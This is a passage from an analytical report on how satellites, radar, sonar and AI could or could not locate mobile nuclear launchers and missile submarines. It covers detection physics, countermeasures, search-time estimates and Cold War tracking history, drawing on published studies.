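CBO also considered the easier case of finding a launcher that has just fired. As SpaceNews reported, 35 to 45 satellites would have a 95 percent chance of locating it. CBO assumed that the crew would drive off about five minutes after the launch, after which the launcher would be virtually impossible to tell from other vehicles nearby. Catching a launcher after it has fired may prevent it from firing again, but a first strike requires finding it before it fires.

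*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, treated tracking and attack as one problem. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran repeated random simulations to test whether they would detect launchers. Other models tracked how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location grew and calculated how to cover the areas where launchers might be with warheads. MacDonald then simulated attacks on a nuclear equal and on a weaker state. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, and more under some conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. The defender still had countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and MacDonald thought such tracking systems were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles.

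According to a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*, an attacker has to track the whole launcher force for days or weeks before a strike, through night and bad weather. The attacker wants to hit every launcher at nearly the same time, but some will always be hidden when its leader has to decide, so it needs to know which hiding place each one entered. Crews can make tracking harder by predicting when satellites will pass and driving only in the gaps.

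The attacker's uncertainty about a launcher's location grows with each of these gaps. In a 20-minute gap, a launcher traveling at 40 km/h can move about 13 km and hide again. If the attacker never finds it, ten such moves could take it 133 km from the last sighting, leaving a circle of about 56,000 square kilometers to search, about the size of Croatia. That is an upper limit, because roads wind and the crew needs a good hiding place at the end of every move. Images of empty roads also help the attacker. Each one rules out a road at that moment, and software can combine thousands of such results into a map of where each launcher is most likely to be. AI is well suited to this task, but it has little useful data if crews never drive within view of a satellite.

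In a 2023 talk at Stanford, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald made the same complaint about other studies, arguing that they implicitly assume mobile missiles will be operated badly. The criticism is fair for studies that only count visible roads, but it doesn't establish how well real crews would operate the missiles. Following a strict timetable of short moves for weeks is demanding, and one truck that breaks down in the open may give away a hiding place. A few such mistakes matter a great deal if the force is small.

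### Which assumptions have aged

The studies from 2007 assumed a few large and very expensive satellites. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, according to Fetter and Sankaran, and SpaceX's larger Starship could lower that to $500 if a launch cost $50 million. Satellites have also become smaller and cheaper. Canada's RADARSAT-1, launched in 1995, weighed 2,750 kg and cost about $840 million in 2022 dollars. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites that weighed 85 kg each, cost $5 million to $10 million apiece, and produced much sharper images than RADARSAT-1. At least four other companies planned similar constellations.

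Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these small radars can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as the large ones in CBO's study. It would therefore take about 100 of them, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total, to match one of CBO's satellites, which would have cost about $1 billion. The cost of scanning a square kilometer has hardly fallen. But 100 satellites can spread out around the Earth and observe each place far more often than one can, and tracking requires frequent observation. However, their small antennas make slow vehicles harder to distinguish from the ground.

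On the same figures, matching the capacity of 50 of CBO's satellites would take about 5,000 small ones. They would cost $25 billion to $50 billion to build and less than $1 billion to launch at Falcon Heavy prices, not counting operating costs and replacements. This conversion is crude, and MacDonald's satellites were not the same as CBO's, but it suggests that frequent radar coverage could now cost less than a few hundred billion dollars. The United States or China could afford tens of billions over a decade if it wanted the system badly enough.

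Recent military orders also point to lower prices. In December 2025, the US Space Development Agency awarded about $3.5 billion for 72 missile-tracking satellites, or about $49 million each, according to New Space Economy. These satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of missiles, so their price is only a rough guide to what a radar satellite would cost. But the order shows that the American military now buys dozens of satellites at a time, each for a small fraction of the price CBO expected.

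Governments are expanding their imaging fleets mainly for conventional war, but a satellite built to follow tanks or warships can also look for nuclear launchers. Fetter and Sankaran write that China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years before mid-2024 as part of an effort to improve surveillance and targeting. In May 2024, the US National Reconnaissance Office was about to launch the first batch of a new imaging constellation, according to a SpaceNews report listed by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. ICEYE argued in *Beyond Golden Dome* (2025) that American missile defense should include persistent monitoring for signs that a launch is coming, and the company is well placed to sell that service.

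Data processing has changed even more than price. CBO wrote that the software for separating moving targets from the background was arguably the program's most critical technical challenge. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear proliferation specialist, questioned in an Inside Science article on Lieber and Press's work whether anyone could combine so much satellite data reliably and deliver it in time. AI has made the volume of data much easier to handle. Reliability is still a problem, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar terrain and even a low false-alarm rate can produce too many false detections for a search to handle.

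The Cipher Brief describes radar, optical satellites and AI as a system that can already provide "constant almost real-time global surveillance." The published numbers don't support that claim for mobile launchers. By Fetter and Sankaran's comparison, ICEYE's 18 satellites together could survey less than a fifth as much ground as one of the satellites CBO studied, and CBO found that 21 of those would leave gaps. But Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage. If someone builds such a constellation, moving between satellite passes will no longer protect launchers well, and crews will have to rely more on concealment.

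### Countermeasures and the answers to them

The table lists the main ways to protect a launcher, the searcher's best answer to each, and the weakness of that answer.

| Countermeasure | Searcher's answer | Weakness of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nets and radar-deflecting covers | View the launcher from more angles with stronger radars | The number of satellites needed rises steeply as the echo weakens |
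| Tunnels and sheds | Watch the doors, then bomb the entrances | Some entrances may be unknown, and a truck may leave during a gap |
| Decoys | Take sharper images and trace each truck back to its base | Decoys can leave from the same garages |
| Short moves between looks | Add satellites and change their orbits without notice | Maneuvers use up fuel, and crews can wait |
| Jamming | Steer the antenna's beam away from the jammer, or locate and attack it | The defender can scatter cheap jammers far from any launcher |
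| Attacks on satellites | Spread the work over many small satellites and replace losses | Crews need only a short gap to move |

Covers and short moves are the easiest measures to start with, because crews can use them every day in peacetime without alarming anyone. Li recommended that China move a few launchers at a time, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, and hide them at new sites. Clouds block optical satellites, and storing the warheads elsewhere reduces the risk of an accident, though China would then have to hide the warhead depots as well.

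Driving faster enlarges the circle that an attacker has to bombard, but it also makes the launcher easier for moving-target radar to detect. Li therefore assumed 20 km/h for a launcher avoiding radar in peacetime and also considered higher speeds for one trying to outrun an attack. A crew that doesn't know whether an attack has begun may choose the wrong speed.

Tunnels hide launchers from satellites, but building them leaves traces. In 2018, commercial satellite images revealed Sakkanmol, an undisclosed North Korean missile base with deep tunnels for the missiles, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018) reported. An attacker who knows where the base is can aim at a few entrances instead of searching the countryside, provided the launchers are still inside. Tunnels protect best when the defender has many more of them than launchers and changes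 which ones it uses.

Disguise may be harder to defeat than decoys. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary semi-truck and weighed about the same as a loaded one. According to Fetter and Sankaran, even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other semi-trucks on Soviet highways. The searcher's best chance would be to identify the truck as it left its base and never lose track of it, which would involve all the same problems with turns, trees and gaps. Disguise also puts civilian traffic at risk, since an attacker who can't tell the trucks apart may hit all of them.

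Radio traffic could still reveal a disguised launcher. Fetter and Sankaran suggest using hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one, with AI generating convincing messages, or replacing radio with landlines and lasers.

Jamming makes sense because so much of the search depends on radar. No other satellite sensor can do the wide-area search at night and under cloud, so the Stanton Foundation proposal calls radar a potential single point of failure. Steerable antennas of the kind CBO studied can cancel some interference. A jammer also reveals its own position, so a lone jammer beside a launcher would help the other side find the launcher. But jamming a whole region would alert the other side that something serious was happening, and crews probably could not rely on it for weeks before a war.

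Attacking satellites is a still more drastic step. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *2025 Space Threat Assessment* found no known test or use of an anti-satellite missile since its previous edition. Shooting satellites down one at a time works better against nine large radar satellites than against hundreds of small ones. Fetter and Sankaran note that one Falcon 9 rocket could carry 60 of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, so an owner with a similar stock of small radar satellites could replace losses quickly. But the defender may only need to blind the satellites over one region for half an hour. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 km/h can go 20 km, and the attacker has to start looking again.

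## Finding missile submarines

Satellites can photograph a missile submarine in port or on the surface, but they lose it when it dives. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar waves within centimeters. Visible light goes farther but fades within a few hundred meters even in the clearest water. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometers, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening.

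### How passive sonar works

Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes, without sending out any sound of its own. In a nuclear-powered submarine, most of the noise comes from the propeller and the machinery that turns the reactor's heat into motion. Hunters use arrays of hydrophones (underwater microphones) fixed to the seabed or towed behind a ship or submarine. By comparing when a sound reaches each hydrophone, a computer can work out the sound's direction and suppress noise from other directions. The computer then searches for a general rise in noise across many frequencies (broadband detection) or for steady tones from rotating machinery (narrowband detection). In 2018 Japan's navy easily picked up the tones of a Chinese Type 093A attack submarine near the Senkaku Islands, according to *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute,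 a British defense think tank.

Engineers use the sonar equation to calculate whether an array can detect a submarine:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − background noise + array gain − detection threshold

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

The source level is the submarine's loudness one meter away, and the transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the array. Array gain is how well the array suppresses noise from other directions. The detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the software raises an alert. As in image searches, a lower threshold causes more false alarms. When the signal excess is above zero, the array will probably detect the submarine.

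Every term is in decibels, a scale on which 10 more means ten times the power and 3 more means about twice the power. Underwater decibels use a different reference from decibels in air, so the figures make underwater sounds seem louder than they are. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the transmission loss at a range of r meters is 20 log₁₀ r. Sound trapped between the surface and the seabed, or within a layer of deep water, weakens more slowly, with a loss of roughly 10 log₁₀ r.

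*New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas, 2019) cites a 1980s estimate that an American Ohio-class missile submarine has a source level of 90 to 110 decibels. Suppose, using invented values, that the background noise is 65 decibels, the array gain is 20 and the detection threshold is 5. At a source level of 110, the sound can lose 60 decibels on its way to the array and still be detected, which gives a range of 1 kilometer if the sound spreads equally in all directions. At a source level of 90, the range is only 100 meters, which is less than the length of the submarine. Such short ranges help explain why submarines sometimes collide.

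The table shows the factor by which a change of a few decibels alters detection range. Quieting the submarine divides the range by that factor, and improving the array or its software by the same number of decibels multiplies it.

| Change | Sound spreads in all directions | Sound trapped in a layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 decibels | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 decibels | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 decibels | 3.2 times | 10 times |
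| 20 decibels | 10 times | 100 times |

Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that background noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Off Hainan Island, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Such variations can reduce detection range more than decades of work on making submarines quieter has. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that, over the longer term, warming oceans will also change how sound travels and therefore how well submarines can hide.

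Stefanick also reports Chinese researchers' estimates of how far away American acoustic arrays could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| Array and method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed by a ship, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed by a ship, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
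| Large seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly, so the left-hand column matters most. A large seabed array might detect a slow Chinese submarine from tens of kilometers away, but a vessel towing a smaller array would have to come within a few kilometers. These ranges would be much shorter in shallower water.

### What AI adds to passive sonar

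Engineers have traditionally gained decibels by using longer arrays or listening for longer. Doubling the number of hydrophones adds at most 3 decibels, and listening four times as long adds about the same if the noise is steady. Both methods have limits, because long arrays are awkward to tow and the submarine moves while the hunter listens. The ocean also distorts sound differently from place to place and minute to minute, so extra data helps less and less.

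AI can also improve detection by learning what submarines, ships, whales and storms sound like and picking out a submarine's faint sound from the rest. It can process far more data than human operators can. RUSI's Sidharth Kaushal argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors, and that their main problem is having more and messier data than people can sort through.

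*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, International Security, 2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the improvement is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary." Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

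The sonar equation helps explain why better software might make only a modest difference. If AI improved detection by 3 decibels, the range in the earlier example would grow from 1 kilometer to 1.4. A 6-decibel improvement would extend it to 2 kilometers. Hearing the same submarine 50 kilometers away would take an improvement of about 34 decibels, which means detecting a signal 2,500 times weaker. Software can't recover a signal that noise has buried completely, and existing sonar processing already reflects decades of work.

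Stefanick's review of published research similarly finds that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with ocean physics and conventional signal processing, and that they still get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well they perform as noise and sound transmission change from place to place. False alarms are as much of a problem as in satellite searches, because a sonar network may make thousands or millions of decisions an hour.

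Training data is another difficulty. A navy can record its own submarines as often as it likes and the background noise in its home waters all year round, but it will have far fewer recordings of an enemy's quietest missile submarine, especially at patrol speed in the open ocean. Stefanick therefore expects AI to help navies protecting submarines near home more than navies hunting them far away.

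### Active sonar and fiber-optic cables

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. Quieter machinery doesn't help a submarine evade it, so active sonar has become more important as submarines have become quieter. But the sound weakens on the way out and on the way back. If it spreads in all directions, doubling the detection range takes a 12-decibel improvement in performance, compared with 6 decibels for passive sonar.

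The target's crew can also hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives them time to turn away. Special coatings absorb some of the pulse, and a submarine can in principle send out a matching sound to cancel part of the echo. Stefanick cites typical detection ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometers for a 10-kilohertz sonar in the shallow Yellow Sea. Low-frequency pulses travel much farther because seawater absorbs less of their energy, and sonars that use them may detect submarines tens of kilometers away in favorable deep water.

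Hunters using active sonar can reduce their exposure by putting the transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others. The submarine's crew then knows where the pulse came from but not where the receivers are. AI can help match the echoes from many receivers and distinguish a submarine from the seabed, wrecks and schools of fish. A navy defending its own coast can run a network like this continuously because it doesn't mind revealing its presence, whereas an attack submarine deep in enemy waters would reveal its position by using active sonar.

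Fiber-optic cables can work as long passive listening arrays. Passing sound slightly stretches and squeezes the glass, which changes the laser light traveling through it, so equipment on shore can detect vibrations at thousands of points along the cable. Engineers can attach purpose-built sensors or use the cable itself. An ordinary telecommunications cable is usually less sensitive, however, and only the first hundred kilometers or so from shore are easy to monitor. Detection range depends on the same sonar equation that applies to other passive arrays. AI could sort the large volume of data from such a cable, but the cable is fixed in place, and a submarine crew that knows its route can avoid it.

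China completed a shore-based fiber-optic array in 2010. In 2017 its state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Russia has been developing a seabed system called Harmony, and Stefanick cites a report that Russia placed the offshore part of another sonar system up to 160 kilometers from the coast. All these systems cover waters near the two countries' own coasts.

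### Sensing a submarine without sound

A missile submarine is a steel object about 170 meters long, so it disturbs its surroundings even when it is almost silent. The CSIS briefing *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* says that these disturbances could reveal missile submarines, but that there are still major technical barriers to tracking and attacking one at great depth.

**Magnetic and quantum sensors.** A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft carrying a magnetometer can detect the distortion from about a kilometer away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 6 kilometers, the range some proponents claim quantum magnetometers could reach, it is 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometer. A sensor that sensitive would also pick up more natural magnetic variation, and Stefanick thinks decoys could easily fool it. AI can filter out some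 of the natural variation, but even with a 6-kilometer range, searchers would already need a good idea of where the submarine is.

Detecting submarines by their gravity is even less promising. A submerged submarine weighs almost exactly as much as the water it displaces, so it barely changes the gravitational pull around it. Stefanick puts the resolution of gravity surveys by ship and aircraft at 1 to 10 kilometers, far too coarse to pick out a hull. A submarine's electric field stands out from natural noise only within tens of meters, which is enough to trigger a mine but too short a range for searching an ocean.

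**Radar detection of wakes.** A moving submarine leaves turbulence and internal waves (waves between layers of water of different density). These may reach the surface some distance behind the boat and slightly change the roughness of the water, which synthetic aperture radar can record from hundreds of kilometers up. American and Soviet scientists studied the idea intensively from the 1970s. In recent Chinese simulations, a wake could show up in a radar image under the right conditions, but the chances fell sharply if the wind was strong or the submarine was slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are normally both slow and deep.

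AI could search huge numbers of radar images for faint wakes, a kind of pattern recognition it does well. But surface ships, currents and underwater ridges also leave patterns. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can combine a high detection rate with few false alarms against a slow, deep submarine. Radar might work better for a defender using drones to look for attack submarines in shallow water, where the submarines have to stay close to the surface.

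**Laser sensing.** A satellite or aircraft can shine a laser into the sea and measure the light that comes back. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues note that China has a project to find submarines this way at depths of up to 500 meters. This is extremely hard because water weakens the light. If the light loses about 4 percent of its strength with each meter, a pulse that goes down 100 meters and back returns about 3,000 times weaker, and one that goes down 200 meters and back returns about 9 million times weaker.

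Stefanick also calculates the power a satellite's laser would need. The satellite moves at about 7 kilometers per second and would need to land at least three pulses on a hull 10 meters wide, so it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, that takes a 2-kilowatt laser, which would scan only a single line. Covering a strip 10 kilometers wide with lines 10 meters apart would take about 1,000 times as much power. AI may be able to pick out weaker returns, but clouds would still block the light, and they cover 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

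### From one detection to weeks of tracking

A single detection is of little use to an attacker planning a first strike weeks later. A submarine is not confined to roads as a truck is, so if it moves at 9 km/h and the hunter loses it for six hours, it could be anywhere in an area of about 9,200 square kilometers. After a day, that area is about 147,000 square kilometers, larger than Greece.

Finding it again may take months. If a submarine moves unpredictably within a known area, the chance of finding it after time t is roughly:

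P = 1 − e^(−t/T), where T = A ÷ (n × W × v)

The time hunters need to cover a search area once is T = A/(nWv), where A is the area, n is the number of hunters, W is the width of the strip each one searches and v is its speed. Stefanick applies this formula to ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers of Russian or Chinese home waters. Stefanick assumes that the attack submarines search at 10 km/h and detect everything within 10 kilometers on either side, with no false alarms and no interference, and that they already know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in.

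Even with these generous assumptions, the hunters need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding any given submarine. Their chance of finding all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and only 77 percent after 180. An AI system that improved detection by 6 decibels would double the detection range if the sound spread in all directions, cutting the search from 180 days to about 90. That would help in a long war, but it is still far too slow for a sudden crisis.

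In the open ocean, American submarines have at least ten times as much room. With the same number of hunters and the same detection range, the search would take about five years. If the detection range were 1 kilometer instead of 10, it would take about 50 years.

The hunter can avoid this search by following each missile submarine from port, as American attack submarines did with Soviet ones during parts of the Cold War. But passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, and sometimes a rough distance, so the follower has to maneuver and compare directions from several positions to locate its target. It therefore needs to be quieter than the target and able to move faster without making too much noise. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the large advantage in quietness it once had over the Soviet navy.

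Small chances of losing contact with a submarine add up over a patrol. If a follower has a 95 percent chance of keeping contact each day, its chance of keeping contact for 60 days is only about 5 percent. If AI raised the daily figure to 99 percent, the 60-day figure would rise to 55 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI could matter more for following a submarine than for finding it, since a modest daily improvement compounds. Even then, the follower would have only roughly even odds of keeping contact with one submarine for 60 days, and a fleet has several at sea.

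A network of fixed sensors could also track submarines by linking separate detections into routes, but false alarms can form plausible routes too. Stefanick notes that tracking software can fail above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. Adding AI doesn't remove this limit unless it also improves the quality of the detections.

A hunter might try to avoid the problem by attaching a transmitter to the hull. The signal would have to be strong enough to detect from far away, so the submarine's own side could probably detect it too. Navies can also inspect hulls with underwater robots before each patrol.

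**Underwater drones.** Drones carry the same sensors as other vessels, so their detection range is no better, and it is often worse because their arrays are short and close to their own motors. But a navy can buy many of them, and AI could let them navigate, search and react without a crew. Limited stored energy is a harder problem than autonomy. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an advanced hydrogen and oxygen power system, which could travel 560 kilometers at 19 km/h, or 2,780 kilometers over about 12 days at 9.3 km/h. Diesel engines give longer range but make much more noise.

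Drones would therefore have to follow a submarine in relays. Stefanick assumes a drone can call for a replacement from up to 10 kilometers away, a generous range for a signal the submarine's crew is not supposed to notice. If a submarine could go anywhere in an area of 10 million square kilometers, about 100,000 replacements would have to be waiting, spaced 10 kilometers apart. Many more drones would be in transit or under repair.

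This estimate depends heavily on the spacing. With a drone every 50 kilometers, the total falls to 4,000, but the nearest replacement could be 35 kilometers away and take almost four hours to arrive at 9.3 km/h. The follower would also have to send a much louder signal or surface to use a satellite. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* presents drones as a greater threat. It argues that slow, small drones are hard for a submarine to detect, and that the American military should assume drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. It also acknowledges that drones first need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar, so the disagreement is partly about how soon engineers will overcome those limits. Drones waiting outside a port would need far less endurance than drones spread across an ocean, but the defender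 would also search hardest there.

### Open ocean and defended home waters

American missile submarines patrol alone in the open ocean and rely on staying quiet. They are most exposed at the start of each patrol. Satellites can detect a submarine leaving port, and Russian attack submarines now patrol in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, so American escorts protect missile submarines until they reach a safe place to dive. Stefanick considers missile submarines in deep water essentially invulnerable now and probably for at least the next 20 years. To find them there, an enemy would need an unexpected breakthrough in sensing and then an ocean-wide network, which the United States would probably notice before it was finished.

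The evidence on China supports this for now. Erickson (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Statement for the Record* that China is building layered submarine detection within the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Chinese capabilities are much more limited beyond the chain. Erickson also warned that American undersea advantages are eroding. CSIS's *Building Undersea Power* reports that most scholars still rate China's undersea warfare far behind that of Western navies, though China has begun to address its weaknesses.

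Russian and Chinese missile submarines face more danger as they leave home. Their bases are close to American allies, and they must cross waters that allied sensors may monitor to reach the open ocean. Martinson reports that Chinese naval officers worry that American satellites can track their submarines in port and on the surface. RUSI describes China's current missile submarines as louder than American and British ones, though Russia's newest boats may be almost as quiet as American ones.

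Both countries therefore keep many of their missile submarines in defended home waters, called bastions. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, while China probably uses the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and nearby waters. Longer-range missiles make this easier. According to RUSI, China's JL-3 missile can fly more than 10,000 kilometers, so one fired from the protected waters of the Bohai Sea, between China and Korea, could reach much of the western United States.

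An attack submarine hunting in a bastion has less ocean to search, but it also becomes a target. The defender can use active sonar, aircraft, surface ships, seabed sensors and remote-controlled mines. It can also have a missile submarine pass friendly sensors to expose any submarine trailing it, a practice Cold War analysts called delousing.

Stefanick describes this as two simultaneous searches, in which the hunter looks for the missile submarine while the defender looks for the hunter. If the defender finds hunters at an average rate a, and the hunter finds missile submarines at an average rate b, the chance that the defender succeeds first is a ÷ (a + b). If the defender's rate is three times the hunter's, the defender has a 75 percent chance of finding the hunter first. The defender can increase a by adding sensors near its own coast, where they are much easier to power, repair and connect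 than in a distant ocean.

This is the basis of Stefanick's main conclusion, that new sensors and drones will protect missile submarines near home more than they threaten submarines far away. The argument is persuasive for equipment that has to be in the water, because the defender can install more of it for the same money. It would be weaker for satellites that could find submarines, since distance from shore would hardly matter, so it depends partly on the poor prospects for radar and laser detection. Stefanick also forecasts steady progress over 20 years and doesn't consider what would happen if AI made sensing research ten times faster.

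The best way to hunt missile submarines is to commit enough attack submarines before the missile submarines leave port. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 in 2022. In a war over Taiwan, it would also need them to sink Chinese ships, protect aircraft carriers and watch other coasts. Russia and China face a similar tradeoff, because ships and aircraft guarding a bastion can't fight elsewhere.

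### Decoys, jamming and noise

Mendenhall's *Fluid Foundations* distinguishes two ways to hide a submarine, reducing the signs it gives off or increasing the noise around it. Most navies have concentrated on quieting, but that becomes less useful once a submarine is quieter than the sea around it. In the sonar equation, raising the background noise has the same effect as quieting the submarine. A jammer that adds 20 decibels of noise cuts passive detection range to a tenth if sound spreads in all directions. Ships also raise the background noise unintentionally, and Stefanick reports that noise in the Barents Sea has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as traffic grows.

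Jamming shows the hunter that something in the area may be worth protecting, and it makes it harder for the defender to hear the hunter. The defender can partly solve the second problem by using active sonar or by jamming only some frequencies. Decoys are often more attractive to the defender than jamming because they give the hunter something specific to chase.

A simple decoy is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a real missile submarine. At long range, shallow water removes some of the high frequencies that might reveal the fake. Russia's Rubin design bureau says its Surrogat drone can imitate a submarine and travel more than 1,400 kilometers, but outsiders can't confirm this. Generative AI could produce more varied sounds, but Stefanick expects this to improve decoys without transforming them, because recordings already work fairly well.

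How much decoys help the defender depends on how often the attack submarine meets them and how long each takes to rule out. If the attack submarine has to stop for 10 hours to rule out a decoy after every 10 hours of searching, the 180-day search would take 360 days, giving the defender twice as long to find it. AI could reduce the delay by recognizing decoys sooner. But if it wasn't trained on recordings of the real missile submarine under the same conditions, it may mistake that submarine for a decoy.

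### Will the oceans become transparent?

The best-known forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide comes from *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University. They estimated an 80 percent chance that the oceans will be transparent by the 2050s, meaning that states will be able to sense them in enough detail to detect large objects such as submarines. They expect this to come from a dense network of drones, satellites and seabed devices using many kinds of sensor at once, including chemical and biological ones.

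The team chose ten factors, such as batteries, underwater communications, ocean modeling and methods of avoiding detection, and judged how strongly each would affect the others. For example, it estimated a 75 percent chance that drones would be good enough to form the network if underwater communications improved enough. The team added opinions based on 16 scientific and technical publications and used software to combine all of these judgments into a final probability. When the team assumed no progress in avoiding detection, the result rose to 88 percent. When it removed the advantages of favorable geography, the result fell to 71 percent. With both changes, it was 83 percent.

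These percentages depend on the team's judgments, some of which look weak. The team cited a paper on detecting sharks from DNA in seawater to support a 90 percent chance that new sensors will detect the next generation of quiet submarines. It used one 2015 think-tank report as evidence for eight of the ten factors. The model contains no detection ranges, search areas or numbers of sensors, so it can't show whether the imagined network is physically practical. Williams, a member of the team, calls the model "inherently subjective" in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) and expects others to revise it as evidence accumulates.

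The study has a reasonable argument for looking beyond today's sensors. A discovery that nobody is working on now may matter within 30 years, and a hunter needs only one kind of sensor that works. Sanchez and Stefanick are more convincing about technologies that exist or that engineers can already describe, but they are less able to rule out a surprise in the 2050s. Even then, sensors that can sometimes detect submarines would not necessarily let an attacker follow every submarine for weeks.

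Some forecasts are much bolder. David Stupples, an electronic warfare researcher at City St George's, University of London, thinks the oceans could become transparent by the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. In August 2025, a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system that could leave a submarine with only a 5 percent chance of escape, according to Chen's South China Morning Post article, *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. The system combines data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of temperature and salinity, then recommends where to search next.

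DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the system located its target in about 95 percent of computer simulations, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys. RUSI says the simulations assumed many layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably detailed data on what the target sounds like. The simulations support the idea of using AI to run a dense sensor network but don't show that China has built one. RUSI expects such networks to work mainly in waters China already controls and in narrow passages, and doubts that China could achieve the same density over larger areas.

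This makes the Chinese claim more worrying for American attack submarines near Taiwan than for American missile submarines in the mid-Pacific. A helicopter can reach only a small part of the ocean, so someone must first tell its crew roughly where to look. The system could also help China protect its own missile submarines by driving away attack submarines that try to follow them.

This difference between fleets also matters in a dispute over Lieber and Press's work. They based part of their case on American success against Soviet submarines, which owed much to better hydrophones and data processing, and expected further advances to help hunters again. Snyder and Pelopidas object that this assumes the conclusion and ignores physical limits. They argue that any serious assessment of American submarines must begin with the maximum range at which an enemy could hear one, and that Lieber and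 Press never estimated it.

Lieber and Press had answered a similar objection in March 2018 from the physicist Alvin Saperstein, who argued that no improvement consistent with known physics would stop submarines from retaliating. They replied that submarines had not always been secure and doubted they would be in the future. New American boats will have to evade sensors that rivals develop over the next 30 to 40 years, and Russian and Chinese boats face an even harder task because the United States leads in undersea warfare.

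Missile submarines have been vulnerable without their owners realizing it, so Saperstein's confidence goes too far. But Snyder and Pelopidas are right that past success against noisy submarines is weak evidence of danger to very quiet ones. The array in the earlier example could detect a submarine with a source level of 130 decibels from 10 kilometers away. That range falls to 1 kilometer at 110 decibels and 100 meters at 90 decibels. Software improvements worth a few decibels could matter a great deal for a noisy Chinese submarine passing a seabed array, while making almost no difference to an American one in the middle of the Pacific.

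## What real hunts for hidden forces have achieved

The United States hunted Soviet submarines for decades, very successfully for part of that time. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) used declassified documents and officials' recollections to reconstruct this effort and a later hunt for Soviet mobile missiles. They argue that both the submarines and the missiles were more vulnerable than most analysts believed.

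### Soviet submarines and mobile missiles

Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so those from the main bases in the northwest had to sail into the Atlantic between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy listened for them with a network of seabed hydrophones called SOSUS. SOSUS could detect submarines from hundreds of miles away because a deep layer of the ocean trapped their sound.

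SOSUS gave only a rough position, so the Navy used it to direct patrol aircraft and quiet attack submarines to the right area. An attack submarine then followed the Soviet boat, sometimes for its entire patrol. When the submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again, which mattered greatly because even a small daily chance of losing contact adds up over a patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were trailing.

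Tracking Soviet missile submarines became harder in the 1970s, when the Soviet navy introduced the Delta class. Its missiles could reach the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships could protect the submarines and the sea was too shallow for the deep sound layer. The US Navy adapted by towing long arrays closer to Soviet waters, developing hydrophones that it could lay at short notice and detecting submarines as they left port. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed the timing of patrols. Intelligence centers combined this information in a daily report on where Soviet submarines were.

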